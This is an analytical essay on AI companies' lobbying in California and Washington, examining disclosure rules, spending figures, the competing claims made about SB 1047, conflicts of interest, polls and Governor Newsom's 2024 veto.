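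Behested payments are donations that a company makes to a charity or public cause because a California official asked for them. Piedmont Exedra reported that Meta made 34 of these in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties. The official receives no money personally but may get credit for the gift, and the company may get goodwill. A spokesperson for Newsom said the payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making".

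Google made one such payment that year, of $10,000, at the request of Scott Wiener, who was then carrying SB 53, which put new requirements on developers of large AI models, including Google. The records of this payment and of Meta's donations show a request and a payment, but not what either company got in return. Anyone who treats Meta's donations as evidence that it bought Newsom therefore has to explain why Google's donation is not evidence that it bought Wiener.

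### What California requires companies to disclose

California's voters created the state's lobbying disclosure system in 1974 by passing the Political Reform Act, a ballot initiative. According to the *Lobbying Manual* (2019) from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that advises on the rules, the system covers attempts to influence the legislature, state agencies and the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill. Organisations that employ lobbyists must file a report every quarter, as must anyone else who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing state decisions.

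A report divides spending into four categories: payments to lobbying firms, payments to the organisation's own lobbyists, "activity expenses" such as gifts to officials, and "other payments to influence". The last category includes advertising, polling, consultants and campaigns to get the public to write in. The Fair Political Practices Commission's fact sheet *Lobbying* (2016) tells private filers to name anyone who received $2,500 or more of this money in the quarter, and to add a code for the main purpose, such as "A" for advertising. This rule took effect in October 2016. Before then, a company had to report only the total, according to *Spotlight on Lobbyist Employers*, a guide by the law firm Nossaman. Under the old rule, the public would probably not have learned from Google's report where most of its $10.7 million went.

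In California, lobbying filers must list the bills they "actively lobbied", meaning that they contacted an official about the bill or told someone to. They don't have to say how much they spent on each. In a sample form from the Fair Political Practices Commission, an association pays a lobbying firm $9,000 for work on three bills, with no split between them. California requires much more detail about small gifts, and another sample form has a separate entry for a $9.50 get-well gift basket for a senator's daughter.

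CalMatters points out that the rules also don't require anyone to disclose which offices or staff members met with lobbyists, or which lobbyist worked on which bill. This is a serious gap for bills on the suspense file, because committees often give no reasons for their decisions on them. A company's quarterly report would look the same whether or not its lobbyist met the committee's staff the day before the decision.

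Much of the lobbying by a company's other employees also goes unreported, because their pay counts only if they spend at least 10% of their working time in a month on it. A chief executive who spent one working day a month phoning legislators would fall below that. These thresholds may explain why Anthropic reported nothing in 2024, since a few employees can write a detailed letter without spending much time or money.

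The reports also come too late to help anyone following a bill. Reports for July to September, when the session ends and the governor signs or vetoes bills, are not due until 31 October. In 2024 that was a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no voter could have looked up that summer's spending while the bill was pending.

Quarterly totals also make it hard to check claims about shorter periods. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the 2025 session to fight AB 1064, her bill on children's use of AI chatbots, which Newsom vetoed. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found that Google and Meta both listed the bill and that their spending jumped in the second half of the year. That fits her claim, but quarterly totals can't confirm the week or the amount.

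Adding reports together can also count the same money twice. Google reported the $7 million it paid the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and the association reported the same money when it spent it. The association's total for 2024 was nearly $7.4 million, including Google's $7 million. Adding the two entries gives about $14.4 million, almost twice the real amount. CalMatters put all lobbying of California's government in 2024 at a record $540 million, but acknowledged that the total counts some payments more than once.

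### Google's third quarter of 2024

Google's report for July to September 2024 is the best place to see how far a headline figure can mislead. Before that quarter, the company had never spent more than $1.3 million on lobbying California in three months. CalMatters broke down most of the $10.7 million from the disclosures:

| Google's payments, July to September 2024 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Total reported | $10.7 million |
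| To the Computer & Communications Industry Association | $7 million |
| To the California Taxpayers Association | $2.75 million |
| Left for everything else | About $950,000 |

The two associations ran television and social media advertisements against two bills that would have made large technology platforms help pay for journalism. One was AB 886, by Buffy Wicks, who also chaired the committee that released SB 1047 from the suspense file. The other was by Steve Glazer, a state senator, who estimated that it would raise $500 million a year. The $9.75 million that Google gave the associations was about 2% of that annual sum, although other platforms would also have contributed to it. Wicks dropped AB 886 in August in return for a deal in which Google would pay $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms and also give money to an AI programme.

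The remaining $950,000 or so covered more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying of the governor's office and several state agencies. Spread evenly over the bills alone, it comes to less than $32,000 each. Google probably spent more than that on SB 1047, which it publicly opposed and which CalMatters described as a priority for the company. But even if Google spent the entire remainder on SB 1047, that would be less than a tenth of the headline figure.

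The $950,000 that remained after excluding the advertising money was still large for Google. The company had averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of 2024 and had spent about $120,000 in the third quarter of 2023, so the usual end-of-session rush doesn't fully explain the sharp increase. SB 1047 may have caused some of it, and the journalism bills probably caused some too, because Google was negotiating over them at the same time.

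Wiener told CalMatters that Google was a leading voice against his bill, but that its lobbying in the Capitol seemed to concentrate on journalism. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he said. "It was much more online and on social media." Wiener had every reason to blame a rich company's lobbying for the death of his bill, so his account is strong evidence about what Google did in the legislature. It is weaker evidence about the governor's office, where he could not see who was calling.

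Later accounts did not separate Google's spending on the media bill from its spending on AI legislation. In 2025 CalMatters wrote that the spending spree came when Google was "fighting a media bill and AI regulations". According to the 2026 analysis, Google had spent $10 million to defeat both. Neither statement is strictly wrong, but a reader could easily conclude that Google spent millions of dollars lobbying on SB 1047.

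### What other AI companies spent in California

The companies most involved with SB 1047 reported much smaller sums for 2024.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About $11.2 million to September | Over $3.5 million |
| Meta | About $640,000 to September | At least $4.6 million |
| a16z | Under $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | Over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | Over $155,000 |

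Some of the 2024 figures are estimates. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 from January to June on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters. Subtracting Google's share leaves a little under $280,000 for Meta, Facebook's owner, which spent nearly $366,000 in the third quarter. The upper limit for a16z's 2024 spending comes from Piedmont Exedra, which described the firm's 2025 spending as a record. The firm also invests heavily in cryptocurrency, so some of its lobbying may have been unrelated to AI.

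OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and spent less than $140,000 on lobbying California in 2024, its first year as a lobbying employer there. That small sum is evidence against the idea that AI developers simply outspent everyone on the bill, though OpenAI could still have had influence, since a public letter from a famous company costs almost nothing. Meta's lobbying spending rose to at least seven times what it had spent in the first nine months of 2024, but that increase came in 2025, the year after the veto. Meta also gave far larger sums to campaign committees in 2025, which is a separate form of influence.

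Filings for the first half of 2026 show that Anthropic spent nearly $90,000 in California and Amazon spent more than $500,000 on 33 measures, according to Local News Matters. Anthropic paid a lobbyist to work on data centres but said it neither supported nor opposed any specific bill. That may be true, but it makes the company's aims difficult to check. Pacific Gas & Electric, the utility, reported $2.86 million for April to June and said that less than 5% of it, or at most about $143,000, concerned data centres. The state does not require this breakdown on its form, so the percentage comes only from the company.

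Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, counted at least $2.5 million of tech company lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025. Meta alone spent almost twice that over the whole year. Doubling half-year figures like this one would probably underestimate the full year, because companies spend most when the legislature is about to decide.

### Whether lobbying gets results

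CalMatters found that corporate lobbying in California succeeded about 60% of the time. It compared the public positions that organisations recorded on bills in the 2023–24 session with the bills' outcomes, and counted a success when an organisation opposed a bill that failed in the legislature or supported one that passed. CalMatters thought 60% was probably an undercount, because a difficult bill can take several years to pass and counts as a failure in each session until it does.

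This method does not account for vetoes. SB 1047 passed both houses, so Google's opposition counts as a failure and the bill's supporters count as successful. Yet the same article says, correctly, that Google "got its way" on AI regulation. The method also does not account for amendments. If a company opposes a bill and gets its main requirement removed, but the rest passes, that counts as a loss. Both flaws lead the method to understate what business opponents achieve.

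The missing baseline could also bias the figure in the other direction. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all bills fail regardless of lobbying spending. A company that opposed bills at random and then did nothing would succeed 50% of the time. If it also endorsed a few popular bills that were going to pass anyway, it could reach 60% without changing any votes. Measuring the effect of lobbying would require comparing similar bills that companies did and did not fight, as academic studies attempt to do.

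CalMatters does provide one rough comparison, between organisations:

| Organisation | Lobbying spending in 2024 | Success rate, 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western States Petroleum Association | $17.3 million | About two-thirds of 18 bills |
| Pacific Gas & Electric | Nearly $3.6 million | 31 of 45 bills |
| Service Employees International Union | Nearly $3.4 million | Nearly 70% of hundreds of bills |
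| California Teachers Association | Over $3.1 million | Nearly 70% of hundreds of bills |

The oil companies' association spent about five times as much as either union and did no better, so the table doesn't show that spending more wins more often. The money may still have helped, because the association may have fought bills that were harder to defeat. Unions also have members who vote and volunteer, which lobbying reports don't measure. PacifiCorp, another utility, spent over $13.4 million in 2024 without taking a public position on any bill, so its success rate can't be calculated.

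### Federal lobbying in 2026

AI companies spend much more on lobbying in Washington than in Sacramento. Anthropic spent $1.6 million there in the first three months of 2026, about eight times what it spent in California in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $1 million, and the quarter was a record for both companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

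Older technology companies still spent more. The three largest spenders that quarter were Meta ($7.1 million), Google's parent Alphabet ($4.1 million) and Microsoft ($2.6 million), according to a list that the campaign group Tech Oversight took from Issue One, a political reform group. Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reported that eleven companies spent $20 million in total. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by six of the largest companies in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

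Companies that specialize in AI kept spending more on lobbying. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, so its total for the first half of the year exceeded its total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, still the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

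These totals include companies' work on many subjects, and not all of it opposes regulation. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists fees of $410,000 and $270,000 from a16z to two Washington lobbying firms for work covering both AI and digital assets. For AI-related work alone, lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure doesn't separate clients who wanted more regulation from those who wanted less.

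Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the Project's article notes that some companies favour more oversight. Steinhauser is right that companies have far more money than most of their critics. A company that lobbies for a safety standard may also be pursuing its own interests, so its spending needs as much scrutiny as spending against regulation.

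### What supporters of regulation spend

TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy in California in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra. That was more than OpenAI spent on lobbying the state and about as much as Anthropic spent, but Meta spent about 23 times as much as TechEquity. An advocacy group can therefore compete in Sacramento with a single AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but not with Meta or Google unless it finds allies.

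Unions are the obvious allies for supporters of AI regulation, because they have large lobbying budgets and many of them worry about AI replacing workers. The Service Employees International Union spent $3.4 million on lobbying in 2024, close to what Google spent in 2025, although the union lobbied on hundreds of bills. Supporters can also attract attention without paying for it. Hollywood celebrities and leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047, and Elon Musk endorsed the bill.

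Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, told the Los Angeles Times that its failure demonstrated the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". The industry certainly had more money than the bill's supporters, but Google, the largest spender, put most of its lobbying money into another issue, and the bill passed both houses comfortably. If the industry's influence killed SB 1047, it did so in the governor's office, where a good argument or someone the governor trusted could matter more than lobbying money.

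## How firms supplied arguments, experts and claims about the bill

California's legislators depended on outsiders to explain what SB 1047 would do. At the June 2024 hearing, the Assembly privacy committee allowed each side two witnesses per bill and two minutes per witness, according to the CalMatters transcript, for a total of eight minutes of prepared testimony on SB 1047. Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position.

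Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had longer to study the bill but also relied on outside sources. They cited an article from Factorial Funds, an investment firm, for their estimate that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the bill's computation threshold. Their figure for the size of GPT-4's training data came from a leak posted on Twitter. They took much of their account of AI's dangers from open letters organised by two advocacy groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and they quoted the business group CalChamber at length on the bill's defects.

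### Why outside information matters

The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff explained this dependence in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Legislators have too little time and staff to pursue all their goals. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and vote counts makes one of those goals easier to pursue, so the legislator does more about it without changing their mind. The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be odd if lobbying were mainly persuasion or bribery. It also means that influence can take the form of extra effort by allies, which voting records won't show.

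The three groups that sponsored SB 1047 gave Wiener this sort of help, and trade associations gave it to lawmakers who already had doubts about the bill. The theory fits less well with CalChamber's catch-22 complaint, which led a committee that supported the bill to change it.

Wendy Wagner's "information capture" depends on an agency's duty to consider everything a well-staffed company submits. Legislators have no such duty. In Sacramento, too little information was probably the greater danger, because a confident claim about the bill could circulate for weeks before anyone checked it against the text.

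### Who took sides

Many of the bill's opponents expected it to cost them money, directly or through companies they had invested in. a16z (2024) told Wiener that it managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) asked Newsom, on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund, to veto the bill. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter that more than 130 startup founders signed, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

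| Who | Position | Stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Meta, OpenAI | Opposed | Likely to train covered models |
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Likely to train covered models |
| a16z, Y Combinator, NVCA | Opposed | Investments in AI companies |
| CalChamber, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Funding from member or partner companies |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI | Critical | Publish or host open models |
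| The three sponsors | Supported | Donors and reputations tied to the cause |
| At least 113 current and former AI company staff | Supported | Jobs, past or present, at companies the bill might cover |

The employees' letter, which Wikipedia's article on the bill dates to 9 September, deserves some weight because the signatories, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, backed a law that would burden those companies. But they chose to sign, and 113 people are a small fraction of the companies' staff, so we can't infer from the letter what most AI researchers thought.

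### The case for leaving it to Washington

According to The Markup, Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation". Both claims were forecasts, so nobody could test them by reading the bill.

OpenAI (2024) made a fuller argument in a letter to Wiener of 21 August. It said the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. It argued that federal agencies have the relevant expertise, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would leave everyone with less expertise. OpenAI would have the states handle subjects such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centres and power plants. Trade groups had been arguing for federal regulation for months.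 The argument appears in a coalition letter of 8 May published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged a "no" vote on 23 August.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI did name the safety protocols, the Board of Frontier Models and the attorney general's powers, but it objected to a state having them and proposed no changes to them, so Wiener's claim was close to fair. He also agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported.

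The dispute therefore depended on whether Congress would act. OpenAI listed three federal bills that it supported. It said that one backed the US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing and one paid for AI education, and none of those descriptions includes a safety duty for developers. OpenAI's point about expertise was sound, but it was asking California to wait for a federal law that it could not identify.

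CalChamber and Wiener drew opposite conclusions from the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. CalChamber took them as evidence that a national approach was under way. Wiener (2024) argued that a law requiring companies to do what they had already promised could hardly ruin them. Wiener's argument was stronger on testing, but the bill also exposed companies to audits, fines and lawsuits that they had never volunteered for.

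### Whether developers could go to jail

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August, according to the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so a claim could be true of one version and false of the next. Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which was false of every version. At the time, the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which does not cover honest mistakes. On 1 July Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic.

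a16z had put it more carefully in a published interview, where it warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency could mean jail for perjury. That is right if the misrepresentation is deliberate. In its reply to Wiener on 2 August, a16z accepted that his account of perjury was "generally correct" and moved to a better argument. Officers would have to swear to judgments, such as how large a critical harm might be and how likely the safety protocol was to fail. Lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, and the certificates would become long and useless.

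The second half of that argument is persuasive, because companies already pad the risk disclosures they give investors. The argument about fear of prosecution is weaker, because a prosecutor would have to prove that an officer didn't believe their own estimate, which gets harder as the question gets vaguer. Wiener removed the perjury penalty later that month.

### Whether the bill covered startups

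Wiener told the investors that startups "aren't covered by the bill" because it applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. a16z found a gap in this claim. Under the text of 3 July, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, regardless of how much it spent. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and less as computing got cheaper. Only a few startups had such budgets. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning costs.

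a16z then made a mistake with the same number. It wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, and concluded that the law's reach would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant figure was 10^26, and none of the three was known to reach it.

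The firm was right that this would soon change. It cited an estimate that the computation used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting at 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 within twelve months. But the developers in the firm's example were three of the richest technology companies in the world.

Two other claims in the letter do not match the bill's text. a16z argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the privacy committee's definition of a developer covered only those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computation. a16z also called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that. That money also has to pay for salaries, offices and other models, while the threshold counted only the cost of computing for a single model.

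The remaining disagreement is about the word "startup". A two-year-old company that spends $100 million training a single model is a startup to its investors, but the bill would have covered it. Wiener's office had used more precise wording in February, when *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described the exemption as covering "startups developing less potent models".

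### Whether the bill banned open models

Y Combinator claimed that the shutdown requirement and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban" on open-source AI, and Fortune (2024) reported a similar warning from a16z. If a developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its model, it could not release the model for download.

Early versions of the bill gave people reason to worry because they defined a full shutdown to include copies on machines held by anyone who operated a large computing cluster. That might have included a stranger's copy on a rented server. An exception covered models released under a standard licence, but its wording referred to licences "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", and CalChamber fairly called the exclusions hard to interpret. In June the committee replaced these provisions with a duty to shut down derivatives "controlled by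 a developer".

a16z still objected in August that the new definition listed "a covered model" separately, without the words about control. As grammar this is correct. But the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy fell under the part of the definition that did require control. a16z also feared that hackers would exploit kill switches built into models, although the committee had written the new definition so that developers could put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware.

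The more serious objection concerned a developer's duties before release. A developer could not publish a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and had to consider what the model might do after others had altered it. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much fine-tuning by others. A company that publishes a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut users off, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers, so it would have had to be surer of the model's safety before release. The bill didn't ban open models, but it would have discouraged companies from releasing the most capable ones openly if testing found dangerous abilities. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous one thinks such models could become.

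Critics with less money at stake than a16z raised related problems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. According to IAPP, they objected that definitions were still vague and that the computing thresholds would become obsolete. IAPP also quoted the argument that open-source AI has historically made AI safer and helped people tackle problems such as bias. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the objections have merit regardless of anyone's motives. Outside researchers can examine open models in ways that closed models don't allow. The bill already partly addressed the complaint about thresholds by letting the state update the number of operations.

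### Whether companies would leave California

Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would escape the bill, which would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as the state's privacy law does. a16z answered that the bill contained no such wording, and the definition of a developer in the committee's text indeed doesn't mention California. Wiener was describing how he expected courts to apply the law. California can usually enforce its rules against companies that sell to Californians, so his expectation was reasonable, but he presented it as settled.

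a16z's legal arguments pulled against each other here. The firm claimed that the bill placed such a burden on commerce between states that it violated the US Constitution, and also that developers could avoid the burden by moving out of state. Lawyers often plead alternatives like this. A legislator who wanted to know what the bill would do could not rely on both.

The evidence that companies would leave California was weak. a16z mentioned that HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters to Texas and that Apple was building a large campus in North Carolina, but none of these decisions had anything to do with AI safety rules. Its better example was that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from customers in the European Union because of regulation, though that is different from moving their engineers. OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave but gave no figures.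 Wiener pointed to earlier predictions that Miami and Austin would replace San Francisco, and to the growth of California's technology industry under its privacy law. That record counts against the warnings, but it can't show how a law aimed at five or six companies would have affected those companies.

### Claims by the bill's supporters

In his letter of 1 July, Wiener corrected several false statements but also made one. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill at that time let the attorney general seek a court order over an imminent threat, before any catastrophe, and the committee's summary did not make fines conditional on harm. The error was significant because Anthropic asked him three weeks later to remove enforcement before harm.

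He also assured the investors that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government" to release a model. The committee's staff made the same point in June, but their own amendments would have required a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before release. The statement was literally true because the auditor would not be part of the government, but the practical effect on a company waiting for its certificate might have been much the same.

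Wiener was right that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer. a16z responded that contracts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. That would do little to protect a developer whose model had helped kill people who never signed a contract with the company. But a16z was right that existing law didn't require protocols or audits, and Wiener left those duties out when he described the bill's liability as "profoundly smaller" than existing law.

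Overall, the opponents' public claims were further from the bill's text, especially about jail and certainty. Lovely documented a16z's claim that developers must prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes. The bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and a16z quoted that clause in its own letter of 2 August. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies". The year before, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

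### Experts with money at stake

Both sides relied on scientists who had business interests. On 9 August CalChamber (2024) promoted a Fortune commentary against the bill by "a renowned computer scientist", along with a letter from academics at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The scientist was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had recently co-founded World Labs, an AI startup backed by a16z. Li argued on behalf of universities, small companies and open-source developers, and continued to run World Labs.

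Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored the bill. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Opponents pointed out that mandatory safety tests and audits could bring such a company customers. In July, Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and challenging the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

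Giving up the shares removed Hendrycks's direct financial conflict, although his reputation was still tied to the bill. Li's conflict was less direct. The bill would have covered World Labs only if the company spent heavily on training or fine-tuning a model, but one of its investors was leading the campaign against the bill. Readers should have been told about both ties, though neither makes the expert's argument wrong. One of Li's main points was that a compulsory kill switch would make programmers afraid to build on open models, a worry that the June amendments had already addressed.

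### Polls

Rival polls produced opposite results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran three polls in California. Support was 59% in the first and 70% in the last, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill. A poll for the Center for AI Safety found that 77% supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. CalChamber's poll found 28% in favour and 46% against.

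The wording explains much of the gap. Before asking for an opinion, CalChamber told people that the bill would create a state agency to decide how AI models could be developed, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. Fines were a percentage of a model's computing cost, so a first fine of $20 million would have required a model that cost $200 million to train, and no small startup had one.

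The Center for AI Safety's question was worded in the bill's favor, though it was less slanted. Almost anyone will agree that companies should test products for danger, and the question left out the costs, the fines and the effect on open models. These polls measured how people reacted to a sentence or two about a bill that most of them had probably never heard of. The high figures suggest that the public liked the general idea of safety testing, but they are poor evidence that it wanted this bill.

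### Who informs Congress and federal agencies

Two studies, both at the federal level, examined more systematically how firms supplied information. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach coded passages by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Leach argues that the industry's framing made stronger regulation seem impossible or unpatriotic.

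The article describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which its own appendix doesn't bear out. Eight of the 21 carry the label "tech industry" alone. Three more combine it with research or academia, and two are former insiders, one of whom now works at a university. The total reaches 13 only by including people such as Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who endorsed SB 1047. (The text also gives a count of ten out of sixteen, which doesn't match the list.)

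The direction of influence is also uncertain. Leach pairs an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, who testified that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Hearing transcripts can't show whether senators had absorbed such ideas from the industry long before, or whether the two share a culture in which this way of talking is common.

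Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested information capture quantitatively. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 substantive ones. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

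Businesses included fewer citations than every other group except individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations included between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

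That conclusion is narrow because the study compared comments at equal length, while Wagner's concern was sheer volume. The study also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its most technical material. And a citation count can't show whether an agency believed what it read. The study is still evidence against the simple account in which companies overwhelm officials with research that nobody else can match.

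Citing one's own work was common in every group. More than half of the 779 organisations and people in that part of the analysis did so at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave much of the legal argument to the associations they pay for.

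## The governor's veto and the narrower law signed a year later

By the end of August 2024, SB 1047 had won every vote in both houses. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety law by the same author, Scott Wiener.

### Why a governor is worth lobbying

After the legislature passed SB 1047, its opponents had to persuade only Governor Newsom. He had a month to decide, held no hearing and did not have to say whom he had consulted. An override was very unlikely because the bill had passed the Assembly with six votes fewer than the two-thirds needed, and Democrats would have had to overrule a governor of their own party.

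A governor can't amend a bill, so by September Newsom could only accept or reject the whole text. That suited companies that had not got the changes they wanted, but Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to act on them.

Some of the persuasion was informal. In mid-September, Newsom listened backstage at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco as two AI leaders argued over whether he should sign SB 1047. "Honestly, I take advantage of opportunities like this," he told the Los Angeles Times. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him on stage at the conference.

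### The reasons Newsom gave

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

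Newsom accepted only part of the industry's case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

Wiener summed up Newsom's veto message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Newsom was right that the bill left out smaller models, but that is a reason to widen it, and the veto left models of every size without the bill's rules. A wider bill would also have covered more startups, and Newsom warned in the same message against "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public.

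The two complaints are consistent if the law should regulate by risk instead of size, placing light duties on developers of harmless large models and heavy duties on developers of dangerous small ones. But someone has to test the models to find out which are dangerous, and SB 1047 would have required developers to do that. The setting in which a model is deployed also doesn't matter much for the worst harms the bill addressed, because a person who wants help making a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot released for homework and email.

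Newsom's claim that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system is misleading. The bill imposed duties on developers when they trained and released a model, not each time someone used it. A law firm that used a covered model to summarise documents would have had no duties under the bill. "Stringent" is also debatable. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on Substack that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

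Newsom's objection about evidence is stronger. When the Legislature voted, the bill probably covered no existing model, and the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing its guidance. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped to write it, but their support does not replace measurements. Newsom's objection counts against fixing a threshold or a standard of care too early, but much less against compulsory testing, which would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

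### Who pressed for a veto

Jeremy White and Lara Korte of Politico reconstructed the campaign against the bill in an article that the blog meetrajeshwar (2024) reposted as *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. Much of the pressure came from members of Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, whose district overlaps with hers. She also urged other state legislators to reject the bill before a key vote.

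Seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, signed Lofgren's letter of 15 August. They asked Newsom to veto the bill almost two weeks before the Assembly passed it. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, they argued that methods for reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected deepfakes and misinformation, and that it put California's economy at risk for little gain in safety.

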